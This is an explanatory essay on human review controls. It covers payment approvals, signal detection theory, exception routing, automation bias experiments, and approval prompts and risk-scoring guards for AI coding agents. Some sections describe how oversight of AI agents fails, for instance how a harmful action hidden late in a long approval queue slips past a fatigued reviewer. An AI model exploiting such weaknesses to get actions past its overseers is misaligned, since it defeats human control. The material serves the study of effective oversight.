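# Human review as a control: what reviewers miss under time pressure and with incomplete data, and what changes when they see only exceptions

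## What a review control is and what it needs from the reviewer

A *review control* is a rule that a proposal takes effect only after a person has approved it. Organisations adopt such rules to stop wrong proposals before they do harm. A *proposal* is any decision, action or piece of work by a person or machine that awaits approval, such as a payment that needs a second signature, a program change that another programmer must accept, a prescription on a pharmacist's screen, or a command that an AI system has drafted for someone's computer. The rule guarantees only that someone approved the proposal, and the number of wrong proposals it stops depends on what the reviewer can do with each one in the time available.

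### Four hundred payments in eight hours

Suppose a reviewer in an accounts department has eight hours to check 400 payment proposals, which leaves 72 seconds for each without a break. Eight of the proposals are wrong, so the *prevalence*, the share of proposals that are wrong, is 2%. One of the eight repeats an invoice that the firm paid in March, another has a misplaced decimal point, and a third would send the money to a bank account that a fraudster has substituted for the supplier's. The reviewer sees 49 sound proposals for every wrong one and does not know how many are wrong.

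The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer stops, out of those that reach the reviewer. A reviewer who stops six out of eight has a catch rate of 75%. The catch rate means little without the number of *false alarms*, which are sound proposals that a person or a rule flags or rejects. A reviewer could reach a catch rate of 100% by refusing everything, but then 392 suppliers would not be paid what the firm owes them. Even a reviewer who rejects one sound payment in twenty holds up about 20 sound payments a day.

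To stop the payment with the substituted account, the reviewer needs evidence that is independent of what the proposer submitted, such as the account number in the original contract, or a call to a telephone number that the firm had on file before the invoice arrived. The screen shows a supplier's name, an amount, an account number, a scanned invoice and a note that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details. All of this comes from the proposer, or from whoever deceived the proposer, and the details are consistent with each other, so reading them more carefully won't reveal the substitution.

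Fetching that evidence and comparing it with the proposal both take time. If the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's file each take 20 seconds to open, 12 of the 72 seconds remain for the comparison. The reviewer also needs the skill to see the mismatch, which is easy with two account numbers and much harder with a consultant's fee that is three times the going rate. And the reviewer needs the authority to refuse. A refusal has to hold the payment whether or not the proposer agrees, and the same payment must not go to a more lenient reviewer in the next day's batch.

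Meeting one of these requirements does little to make up for missing another. For example, having an hour for each payment helps little if the reviewer's only document is the forged invoice.

The shortage of independent evidence is clear in the approval prompts of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions on a computer as well as suggesting them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. In 80 reports, users had turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session.

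*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to describe the same requirements more generally. It argues that a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk reliably only with causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Authority to refuse is a form of causal power, and this condition excludes the "pseudo-option", a stop button that isn't connected to anything. Evidence, time and skill all contribute to knowledge. The payment example has so far taken the other two conditions for granted. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which is doubtful at the three-hundredth invoice. Fitting intentions means that the reviewer actually wants to stop wrong payments, but a clerk whose manager judges her by whether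 the queue is empty at five o'clock has a reason to put speed first.

### When a machine makes the proposal or checks it

If software prepares the 400 payments and puts a green tick beside those it has matched to an order, the reviewer may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, as when the reviewer approves the duplicate invoice because it has a tick. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when software that normally warns of changed bank details gives no warning and the reviewer does not look. The paper adds that time pressure, workload and stress can make the bias worse or, in some circumstances, reduce it. So we cannot assume that a hurried reviewer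 relies more on the machine.

One countermeasure is *cognitive forcing*, which makes reviewers record their own judgement before they see the advice. In the accounts department, the screen might hide the proposed amount until the reviewer types in the amount the purchase order supports. This takes up some of the 72 seconds, and it doesn't help a reviewer who has no purchase order.

### Sending only the exceptions

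Another way to deal with having only 72 seconds per payment is to review fewer payments. *Exception routing* sends only selected proposals to a person and lets most through without human review. The *flagger* is the rule or model that selects them. It may be a simple rule, such as "anything above £10,000 or to a new account", or a statistical model trained on past fraud. If it selects 40 of the 400 payments, the reviewer has twelve minutes for each, which is enough to open the files and call a supplier. The other 360 are *unflagged cases*, which no person sees before they go through.

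Reviewing only exceptions certainly saves time, but it may not stop more of the eight wrong payments, because the reviewer can stop only those the flagger selects. The catch rate can mislead here because it counts only the wrong proposals that reach the reviewer. If the flagger selects three of the eight and the reviewer stops all three, the catch rate is 100%, but five wrong payments still go out. Those five are not omission errors by the reviewer, who never saw them.

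Exception routing has become the usual safeguard for AI agents that write and run code. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), agent frameworks typically classify each action and pause the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them, but give users no information about whether the policy for choosing those actions is good. The paper treats human attention as a limited budget. In its hypothetical example, one guard passes five actions a day to its reviewer and another passes five hundred, so a malicious action late in the longer stream reaches a reviewer who has been clicking "approve" for hours. The example shows why an over-cautious flagger can be dangerous too, since each false alarm uses up attention the reviewer might need to catch a wrong action.

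### Review, monitoring and audit

A review control operates before an action takes place. The firm holds each payment until a reviewer has checked it, so the payment is delayed if the reviewer is ill. Monitoring takes place during the action. Someone watches the payments go out and can stop the run. Monitoring doesn't delay payments, but the person watching has to notice a problem and react before too much money has gone. Audit takes place afterwards. An auditor can take a sample of last month's payments, spend an hour on each and talk to the suppliers, and so may find errors that no reviewer could find in 72 seconds, but by then the firm has to ask for its money back.

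"Human oversight" usually covers all of this. Sterz and colleagues include intervening during operation, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's settings. The distinction between checking before an action and auditing after it matters especially for exception routing, because a firm that lets 360 payments through unread can still audit some of them. If an action can't be reversed, such as deleting a database that has no copy, an audit can't repair the damage, so the check has to come first.

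### Who answers for the payment

Having a person approve decisions can provide accountability and legitimacy as well as stop errors. *Better together* (Corrêa) separates the claim that oversight corrects bias and error from the claim that it creates accountability by making a natural person responsible. Someone has to be able to explain why the firm paid, and to bear the consequences if the explanation is bad. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out that an AI system cannot fill that role because nobody can sanction it or hold it answerable. Legitimacy matters too, because someone whose benefit claim has failed may reasonably want a human being to have considered it, even if a machine would have made the same decision slightly more accurately.

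A low catch rate does not by itself defeat these purposes. A reviewer who stops only three wrong payments out of eight can still explain the other five approvals, and the firm still knows whom to ask. The purposes are defeated when the reviewer never had the means to do better. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so taking away what a reviewer needs to catch errors also removes the grounds for holding the reviewer responsible. People seem to feel this themselves. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. A signature obtained under such conditions mainly protects whoever asked for it. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues suspect that some oversight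 exists to make imperfect AI systems look acceptable.

### More proposals than people can read

The effort of making a proposal used to limit, to some extent, how many a reviewer had to handle. AI systems have changed that, most visibly in software. Programmers submit their work as *pull requests*, packages of changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technical head had told them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, output had nearly doubled, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers were increasingly approving them without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which may mean that the extra code was sound or that its faults had not yet been found.

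Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. Of the 239 respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Asked what had changed since AI began to write code, 42% of those who answered said they more often felt pressure to review faster, while 13% felt it less often. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. Authors who could not explain or justify a change, leaving the reviewer without even the proposer's account, had become more common for 49% and less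 common for 26%.

These are the impressions of the roughly 9% of developers who answered the invitation, and none of them measures reviewers' catch rate. They do establish that reviewers are pressed for time on each proposal. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. Organisations have drawn opposite conclusions about whether people should review code. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code, while the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

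### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. The article mentions automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, and it doesn't specify how many errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that compliance tests could therefore range from a checklist to experiments on whether the oversight works. The rule is stricter for remote biometric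 identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, because a false match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law may waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation signed in July 2026, set their start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

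### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of study settles how many of the eight wrong payments a reviewer would stop. Theoretical models can show under which assumptions exception routing lets fewer errors through than reading everything. In laboratory experiments, some researchers give people deliberately wrong advice and count how often they take it. Others shorten the deadline or withhold information to measure how many more errors people miss. Studies closer to daily work use a *planted error*, a known mistake that someone puts into a stream of work to measure how often reviewers stop it, and can test what happens when mistakes are rare. Operating records contain approval rates, override rates and review times for many real decisions, but it is unclear what these figures reveal about errors, because a 99% approval rate could come from a careless reviewer or from a stream of sound proposals.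 Case reports can show which of the reviewer's needs went unmet when a review failed, and what was different when one succeeded. Trials of sending selected cases to people are the most direct test of whether this stops more errors than the usual review. Experience with exception routing in daily use can show whether any gain lasts and what happens to the unflagged cases.

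## Theory: the errors that review catches with and without exception routing

### Checking a machine that works faster

When engineers automate a chemical plant, they usually leave an operator in the control room to check that the automatic controls work and to step in when they don't. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this checking can be impossible. If the decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than the operator, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look "acceptable". But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, human judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting them.

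Suppose the accounts department's software calculates each amount from the delivery records, a table of volume discounts and the day's exchange rate. In 72 seconds, a reviewer can see that £14,300 is roughly what this supplier usually receives, but a 4% overcharge would look just as normal. Bainbridge concluded that a person can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

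The argument applies where checking a decision means making it again, but some checks take much less work. For example, a reviewer can compare an account number with the original contract without knowing how the software arrived at the number. The paper also reports no experiment of its own, and the operators it describes watch a continuous process, whereas a payment reviewer approves separate proposals.

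Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it, which is a reason to use exception routing to give reviewers fewer cases. But she also warned that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who steps in only when something goes wrong lacks this feel and has to act on minimal information. A reviewer who sees only odd payments may similarly lose the sense of what an ordinary payment looks like.

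### Telling wrong from sound, and being ready to reject

A reviewer who catches 30% of wrong payments may be barely able to tell them from sound ones, or may be able to tell them apart but reject only the most blatant. Signal detection theory can distinguish these cases because it provides independent measures of accuracy and bias, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. It applies to a person, a machine or the two together.

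Suppose that every payment arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects those above a certain level. Wrong payments arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound payments look odd and some forged ones look perfect. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and

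d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound payments that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z is 0 for 50%, −0.52 for 30% and −1.64 for 5%.

A reviewer who stops 30% of the wrong payments and rejects 5% of the sound ones, about 20 a day, has a sensitivity of −0.52 + 1.64, or 1.12. If a manager demands more caution, the reviewer can lower the threshold for rejection and stop half of the wrong payments, but at the same sensitivity will also reject 13% of the sound ones, about 51 a day. Stopping three-quarters would mean rejecting about a third of the sound payments. A colleague who stops three-quarters while rejecting only 5% of the sound ones has a sensitivity of 2.32, which the first reviewer can't reach by being stricter.

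Reviewers need better evidence, more skill or more time to get better at telling faulty cases from sound ones, an ability that signal detection theory calls sensitivity. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that overseers search for cues, which must be accessible, observable and timely. A wholly forged file offers no such cues, so sensitivity is zero. A reviewer who then rejects 30% of payments stops 30% of the forgeries and 30% of the sound payments, the same result as rejecting payments at random.

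In the version of the theory in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a reviewer's best threshold for rejecting a payment depends on the prevalence of errors, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the reviewer's sensitivity. If there are 49 sound payments for every wrong one and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewer should reject a payment only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong payment as from a sound one. If, at the same prevalence, a wrong payment costs 49 times as much as a delayed sound one, any evidence that points towards "wrong" is enough. A low catch rate can therefore result from a sensible threshold for rare, inexpensive errors as well as from a poor reviewer. The tests with planted errors address whether real reviewers adjust to prevalence in this way.

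Overall accuracy is a poor measure of review when errors are rare. Someone who approves all 400 payments is right 98% of the time. The reviewer who stops 30% of the wrong payments and rejects 5% of the sound ones makes about 25 mistakes a day, 5.6 missed errors and 19.6 false alarms, and is right only 94% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the more general case of a person who takes advice from an AI system. Being more willing to accept the advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. But a firm that adopts a review control to stop a few expensive errors can't judge it by accuracy, because a missed fraud and a day's delay count equally in that measure.

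*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that advice can move the threshold without a detectable change in sensitivity. In the experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and a control group had no help. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, but overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. People who had only the tools kept a threshold close to the control group's, but took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The participants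 were lay people solving 20 word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to an accounts department. Even so, an evaluation that measures only accuracy could miss a change in which errors people make.

### The break-even condition

Let N be the number of proposals and p the prevalence, so that N × p proposals are wrong. Under full review with a catch rate of c, the number of wrong proposals that take effect is

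N × p × (1 − c)

Under exception routing, the flagger selects a share s of the wrong proposals, and the reviewer stops a share q of those. The reviewer therefore stops s × q of all the wrong proposals, and the number that take effect is

N × p × (1 − s × q)

Both expressions contain N × p, so routing lets fewer errors through only if

s × q > c

Suppose a reviewer who checks all 400 payments catches 30% of the wrong ones. On an average day, the reviewer stops 2.4 of the eight wrong payments and 5.6 go out. Now add a flagger that selects 80% of the wrong payments and 10% of the sound ones. It sends the reviewer 6.4 wrong payments and 39.2 sound ones, about 46 in all, of which 14% are wrong. The reviewer now has about 10.5 minutes for each. If the longer check raises the catch rate to 70%, the reviewer stops 4.5 wrong payments and 3.5 go out. Of those 3.5, the reviewer approved 1.9 and the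 flagger missed 1.6.

These rates are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. With q at 70%, routing breaks even when the flagger selects 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43%, of the wrong payments:

| Share of wrong payments the flagger selects | Never seen | Seen but approved | Total that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 43% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
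| Full review, catch rate 30% | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Routing can catch more errors only by making the reviewer better at each case. It catches s × q of the errors, so if q is no higher than c, it catches fewer than review without routing whenever the flagger misses any. This happens with the forged invoice if the reviewer has no independent record to compare it with. If the flagger selects 80% of the errors, the reviewer's catch rate on flagged cases has to rise from 30% to above 37.5% for routing to catch more errors overall.

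The reviewer can stop no more than the share s of wrong payments that the flagger selects. If careful full review already catches 85% of wrong payments, a flagger that selects 80% will let more through, however the reviewer uses the time saved. Exception routing therefore helps most where full review catches few errors and reviewers would catch many more with extra time.

Making the flagger more cautious would leave the reviewer less time for each payment. A flagger that selects 80% of wrong payments and 10% of sound ones has a sensitivity of 2.12. At that sensitivity, it would have to select about 32% of sound payments to reach 95% of wrong ones. The queue would grow from 46 payments to about 132, leaving 3.6 minutes for each. Only 0.4 wrong payments would go out unseen, but the reviewer would need a catch rate above 59% to catch more wrong payments than before.

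Even a good flagger will send the reviewer mostly sound payments, because sound payments are so much more common. In the worked example, the flagger selects only one sound payment in ten, yet 39 of the 46 payments in the queue are false alarms. Routing still reduces wrongful rejections, from about 20 a day to two if the reviewer rejects 5% of the sound payments they see.

The inequality counts errors regardless of size. If one of the eight wrong payments is a fraud worth £90,000 and the other seven are slips worth £200 each, a flagger that selects only the slips has an s of 88% but misses almost all of the loss. A firm that wants to limit its losses should replace s with the share of the loss that the flagger selects, and measure c and q in the same way.

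Some firms have software mark suspicious cases but still show the reviewer everything. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best policy is then to use two thresholds, requiring less evidence to reject a marked case than an unmarked one. Exception routing takes this to the extreme, since no amount of evidence can lead reviewers to reject a payment they never see. Marking still lets them reject unmarked cases, but it saves no time unless they skim those cases.

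Marking can fail too. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to model an operator who receives alerts from an automatic monitor. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, they found that the operator and monitor together can do better than the operator alone only when the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This is hard to achieve when hazards are rare, because to miss few of them, a monitor has to raise many false alarms.

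### Deciding which cases to send

A flagger needs a rule for when a case is worth a person's time. The classic rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Besides its two answers, the machine has a third option, called the *reject option*, which is to give no answer and leave the case to some other procedure. The name can mislead here, because a machine that "rejects" a payment in this sense only passes it to a person.

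Chow's rule sends a case to a reviewer when the expected penalty for accepting the machine's answer is higher than the penalty for review. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for a review. If the machine's answer is 90% likely to be right, the expected penalty for accepting it is 0.1, so the case should skip review. At 70%, the expected penalty is 0.3, so the case should go to a reviewer. With these penalties, the two-class form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) accepts the machine's answer without review whenever either class has a probability above 80%.

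For payments the costs are far more unequal. If a check takes £8 of the reviewer's time and a wrong payment loses £2,000, a check that always finds the error is worth making whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.4%. Chow's rule does not account for a reviewer who errs more on some cases than on others, and this matters even for the average unflagged payment. In the worked example, 1.6 of the 354 unflagged payments are wrong, or 0.45%. A perfect reviewer would save £9 on average by checking one of them, slightly more than the check costs. A reviewer who finds 70% of errors would save only £6.30, so the check would not be worth making.

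In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included the reviewer's errors in the rule for handing over cases, an approach they called *learning to defer*. They train the model to minimise the errors of the whole system, counting its own errors on the cases it keeps and the person's on the cases it hands over. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same on every case. In their example, a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, does badly with the non-pigmented kind. Based on its uncertainty alone, the model should hand these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the prediction itself.

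A flagger should send the reviewer payments that the reviewer can judge, which may not be the ones that look most doubtful. If the reviewer can spot mismatched account numbers but can't tell that a consultant's fee is inflated, the fee should go to someone who knows the going rate. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model together with the rule for handing cases to the expert, using samples of the expert's past decisions. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, argue that the model should make up for the person's weaknesses, even though another model might have a lower average error.

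The evidence that this method works with real reviewers is weaker than the theory behind it. Madras and colleagues had difficulty obtaining real decisions, so they tested their method on partly artificial data, with simulated decision-makers who were biased or inconsistent. The method also requires records of which past decisions were correct. An accounts department will have recorded the frauds it missed as sound payments, so a flagger trained on those records learns to let similar frauds through.

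### Shared blind spots

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the model misestimates how likely it is to be wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. These can help when the estimates are off by different amounts in different classes, but not with an individual error to which the model assigns a probability near zero.

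Such errors are especially likely with unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity, where the available information doesn't settle the answer, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. An invoice that fits two purchase orders is ambiguous, while a new kind of fraud is novel, and the model may confidently classify it as a sound payment. Models that learn only the boundary between classes mostly have no information about whether a case resembles their training data. A flagger that relies on such a model's confidence will therefore pick out the ambiguous invoice but may well miss the new fraud. A separate novelty detector can help if the fraud looks unusual in the features it measures.

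The problem is worse when the flagger and the proposer share information or methods. Suppose payment software drafts 40 wrong payments, compares every draft with its purchase order, and corrects the 32 that don't match. The comparison can't detect the other eight, so they reach the next stage. If the firm uses the same comparison as its flagger, s is zero, even though the comparison found 80% of the original errors. A supplier's advertised detection rate of 80% may be accurate for errors in general, but s in the break-even formula must be the rate for the errors this proposer leaves behind.

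Experimental evidence gives some support for using separate information. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), participants and an automatic alarm both watched for abnormal states while the participants also did a tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored the same information in some conditions, and partly or wholly independent information in others. The pair's sensitivity fell as the dependence between their information increased, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. For payments, this favours a flagger that uses information the proposer doesn't have, such as the bank's own record of who holds the account.

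Bainbridge argued that people can't watch effectively for rare abnormalities for more than about half an hour, so a plant needs an automatic alarm. But someone then has to notice when the alarm isn't working, and an operator won't monitor it effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. A reviewer under exception routing is in a worse position, because when the flagger stops recognising a type of fraud, the queue gets shorter. Only a check on unflagged cases, such as an audit, can distinguish this from a real drop in fraud.

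### A reviewer who tires

The break-even formula uses fixed values for c and q, but in practice both depend on how much the reviewer has to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates what happens if reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows. Its author, Emre Turan, assembled 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. Some are ambiguous, such as installing a software package, while others disguise a harmful command or look alarming but are harmless. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous.

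The flagger in this setting is a guard that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. The guard lets an action through if its score is below a chosen threshold and otherwise *escalates* it to a person. On this set, the guard had to escalate practically every safe action to avoid missing any dangerous one. If the reviewer never erred, and letting through an action that should be blocked counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

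The simulation replaces that ideal reviewer with one who tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. At a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 50% at the fiftieth and 20% at the sixty-fifth, where it stays. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through:

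| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity tested, more dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action than when some were withheld from review. As in the break-even condition, the comparison is between full review's catch rate and s × q. At a capacity of 25, full review has a catch rate of 43%, while s × q is 58% at the best escalation rate.

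This result depends on the guard as well as on fatigue. Holding actions back helps when the guard removes mainly safe ones, because the reviewer then reaches more of the dangerous ones while still fresh. A mediocre guard can do this, but it has to be better than chance. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the stream and the guard chose at random which ones to escalate, full escalation would be the best policy. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one dangerous action in five, and an action that nobody sees always passes.

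Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human reviewers, and describes the advantage of partial escalation as a direct consequence of assuming that reviewers tire. The curve is generous at the start, since a fresh reviewer never misses anything. It depends only on the number of reviews, so the reviewer doesn't get more time per action when there are fewer actions to review, and doesn't recover after a break. Tests with real people, described later, give some idea of how performance changes over a session.

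The labels marking which actions were dangerous are also debatable, because they are Turan's judgement alone. To test how far others would agree, Turan had a language model label the same actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with strict compliance. These personas agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious persona called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The majority verdict matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions. No human reviewers took part, so the score may not reflect how much people would disagree.

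The best escalation rates of 64% and 72% don't apply to ordinary work either. Two-thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, so even a perfect guard would escalate 66% of them. A perfect flagger in the accounts department would send the reviewer only eight of 400 payments.

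## Laboratory experiments on accepting wrong advice

Turan's simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action until fatigue sets in. Laboratory experiments test whether people are that reliable when fresh. The researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so they can count how often people accept it. A firm can rarely do this with its own payments. In most of these experiments, a machine proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, so the share of wrong answers people reject is a catch rate.

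### A flight simulator with an imperfect assistant

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simple flight simulator with a computerised assistant to people who flew it without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the task. Eighty students took part, half of them with the assistant. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

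The assistant announced events and recommended which button to press. It gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and for another six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told participants that the assistant could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. These are the averages per participant:

| | With the assistant | Without it |
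|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People flying without the assistant missed almost none of the six events that came without a prompt, so the events were easy to see. People with the assistant missed two in five of these events, and nearly a quarter of this group followed all six wrong recommendations.

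Even so, the assistant improved performance overall. With it, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that it handled correctly and about six fewer on the other 12. If these rates held, the assistant would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about a fifth of events. But a firm pays a reviewer to catch the cases that the software gets wrong, and on those the students with the assistant did much worse.

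On average, the students estimated the assistant's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. Those who felt they could hand it responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

It is unclear whether the students failed to look at the gauges or looked and followed the assistant anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls failing to look weak automation bias, and looking but still following the assistant strong automation bias. The difference matters for exception routing because extra time helps a reviewer who hasn't opened the supplier's file, but does little for one who has read it and still trusts the green tick.

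### Why missed prompts matter for flags

A reviewer who sees every payment, with the suspicious ones marked, can still catch a wrong payment that the software missed. Skitka and colleagues' result suggests that people get worse at this once they expect a prompt. In the accounts department, the reviewer who caught 30% of wrong payments without software may catch fewer than 30% of the unmarked ones. Omission errors therefore reduce the advantage of marking suspicious payments over exception routing.

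Alberdi (2009), writing about omission errors with alerting systems, argues that calling this behaviour over-reliance can mislead, because several mechanisms produce it and training or new procedures do not address all of them. For example, a reviewer with 72 seconds per payment has a good reason to spend that time on the marked payments.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in the simulator. This complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

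### Pilots and radiologists

Professional pilots make the same errors as students flying for course credit, who may care less. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

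In another experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some remembered signs that they had expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for a firm that relies on the reviewer to explain an approval afterwards, because a reviewer may sincerely recall a check that never took place.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects doctors. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. For each image, the radiologist chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in breast images. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

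| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made radiologists much more accurate when the advice was wrong but made little difference otherwise. Still, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggested category that was too high.

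The radiologists had advice for every image, so these figures compare good advice with bad advice and do not show how much worse bad advice is than none. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate, and the radiologists might have misjudged those even without advice.

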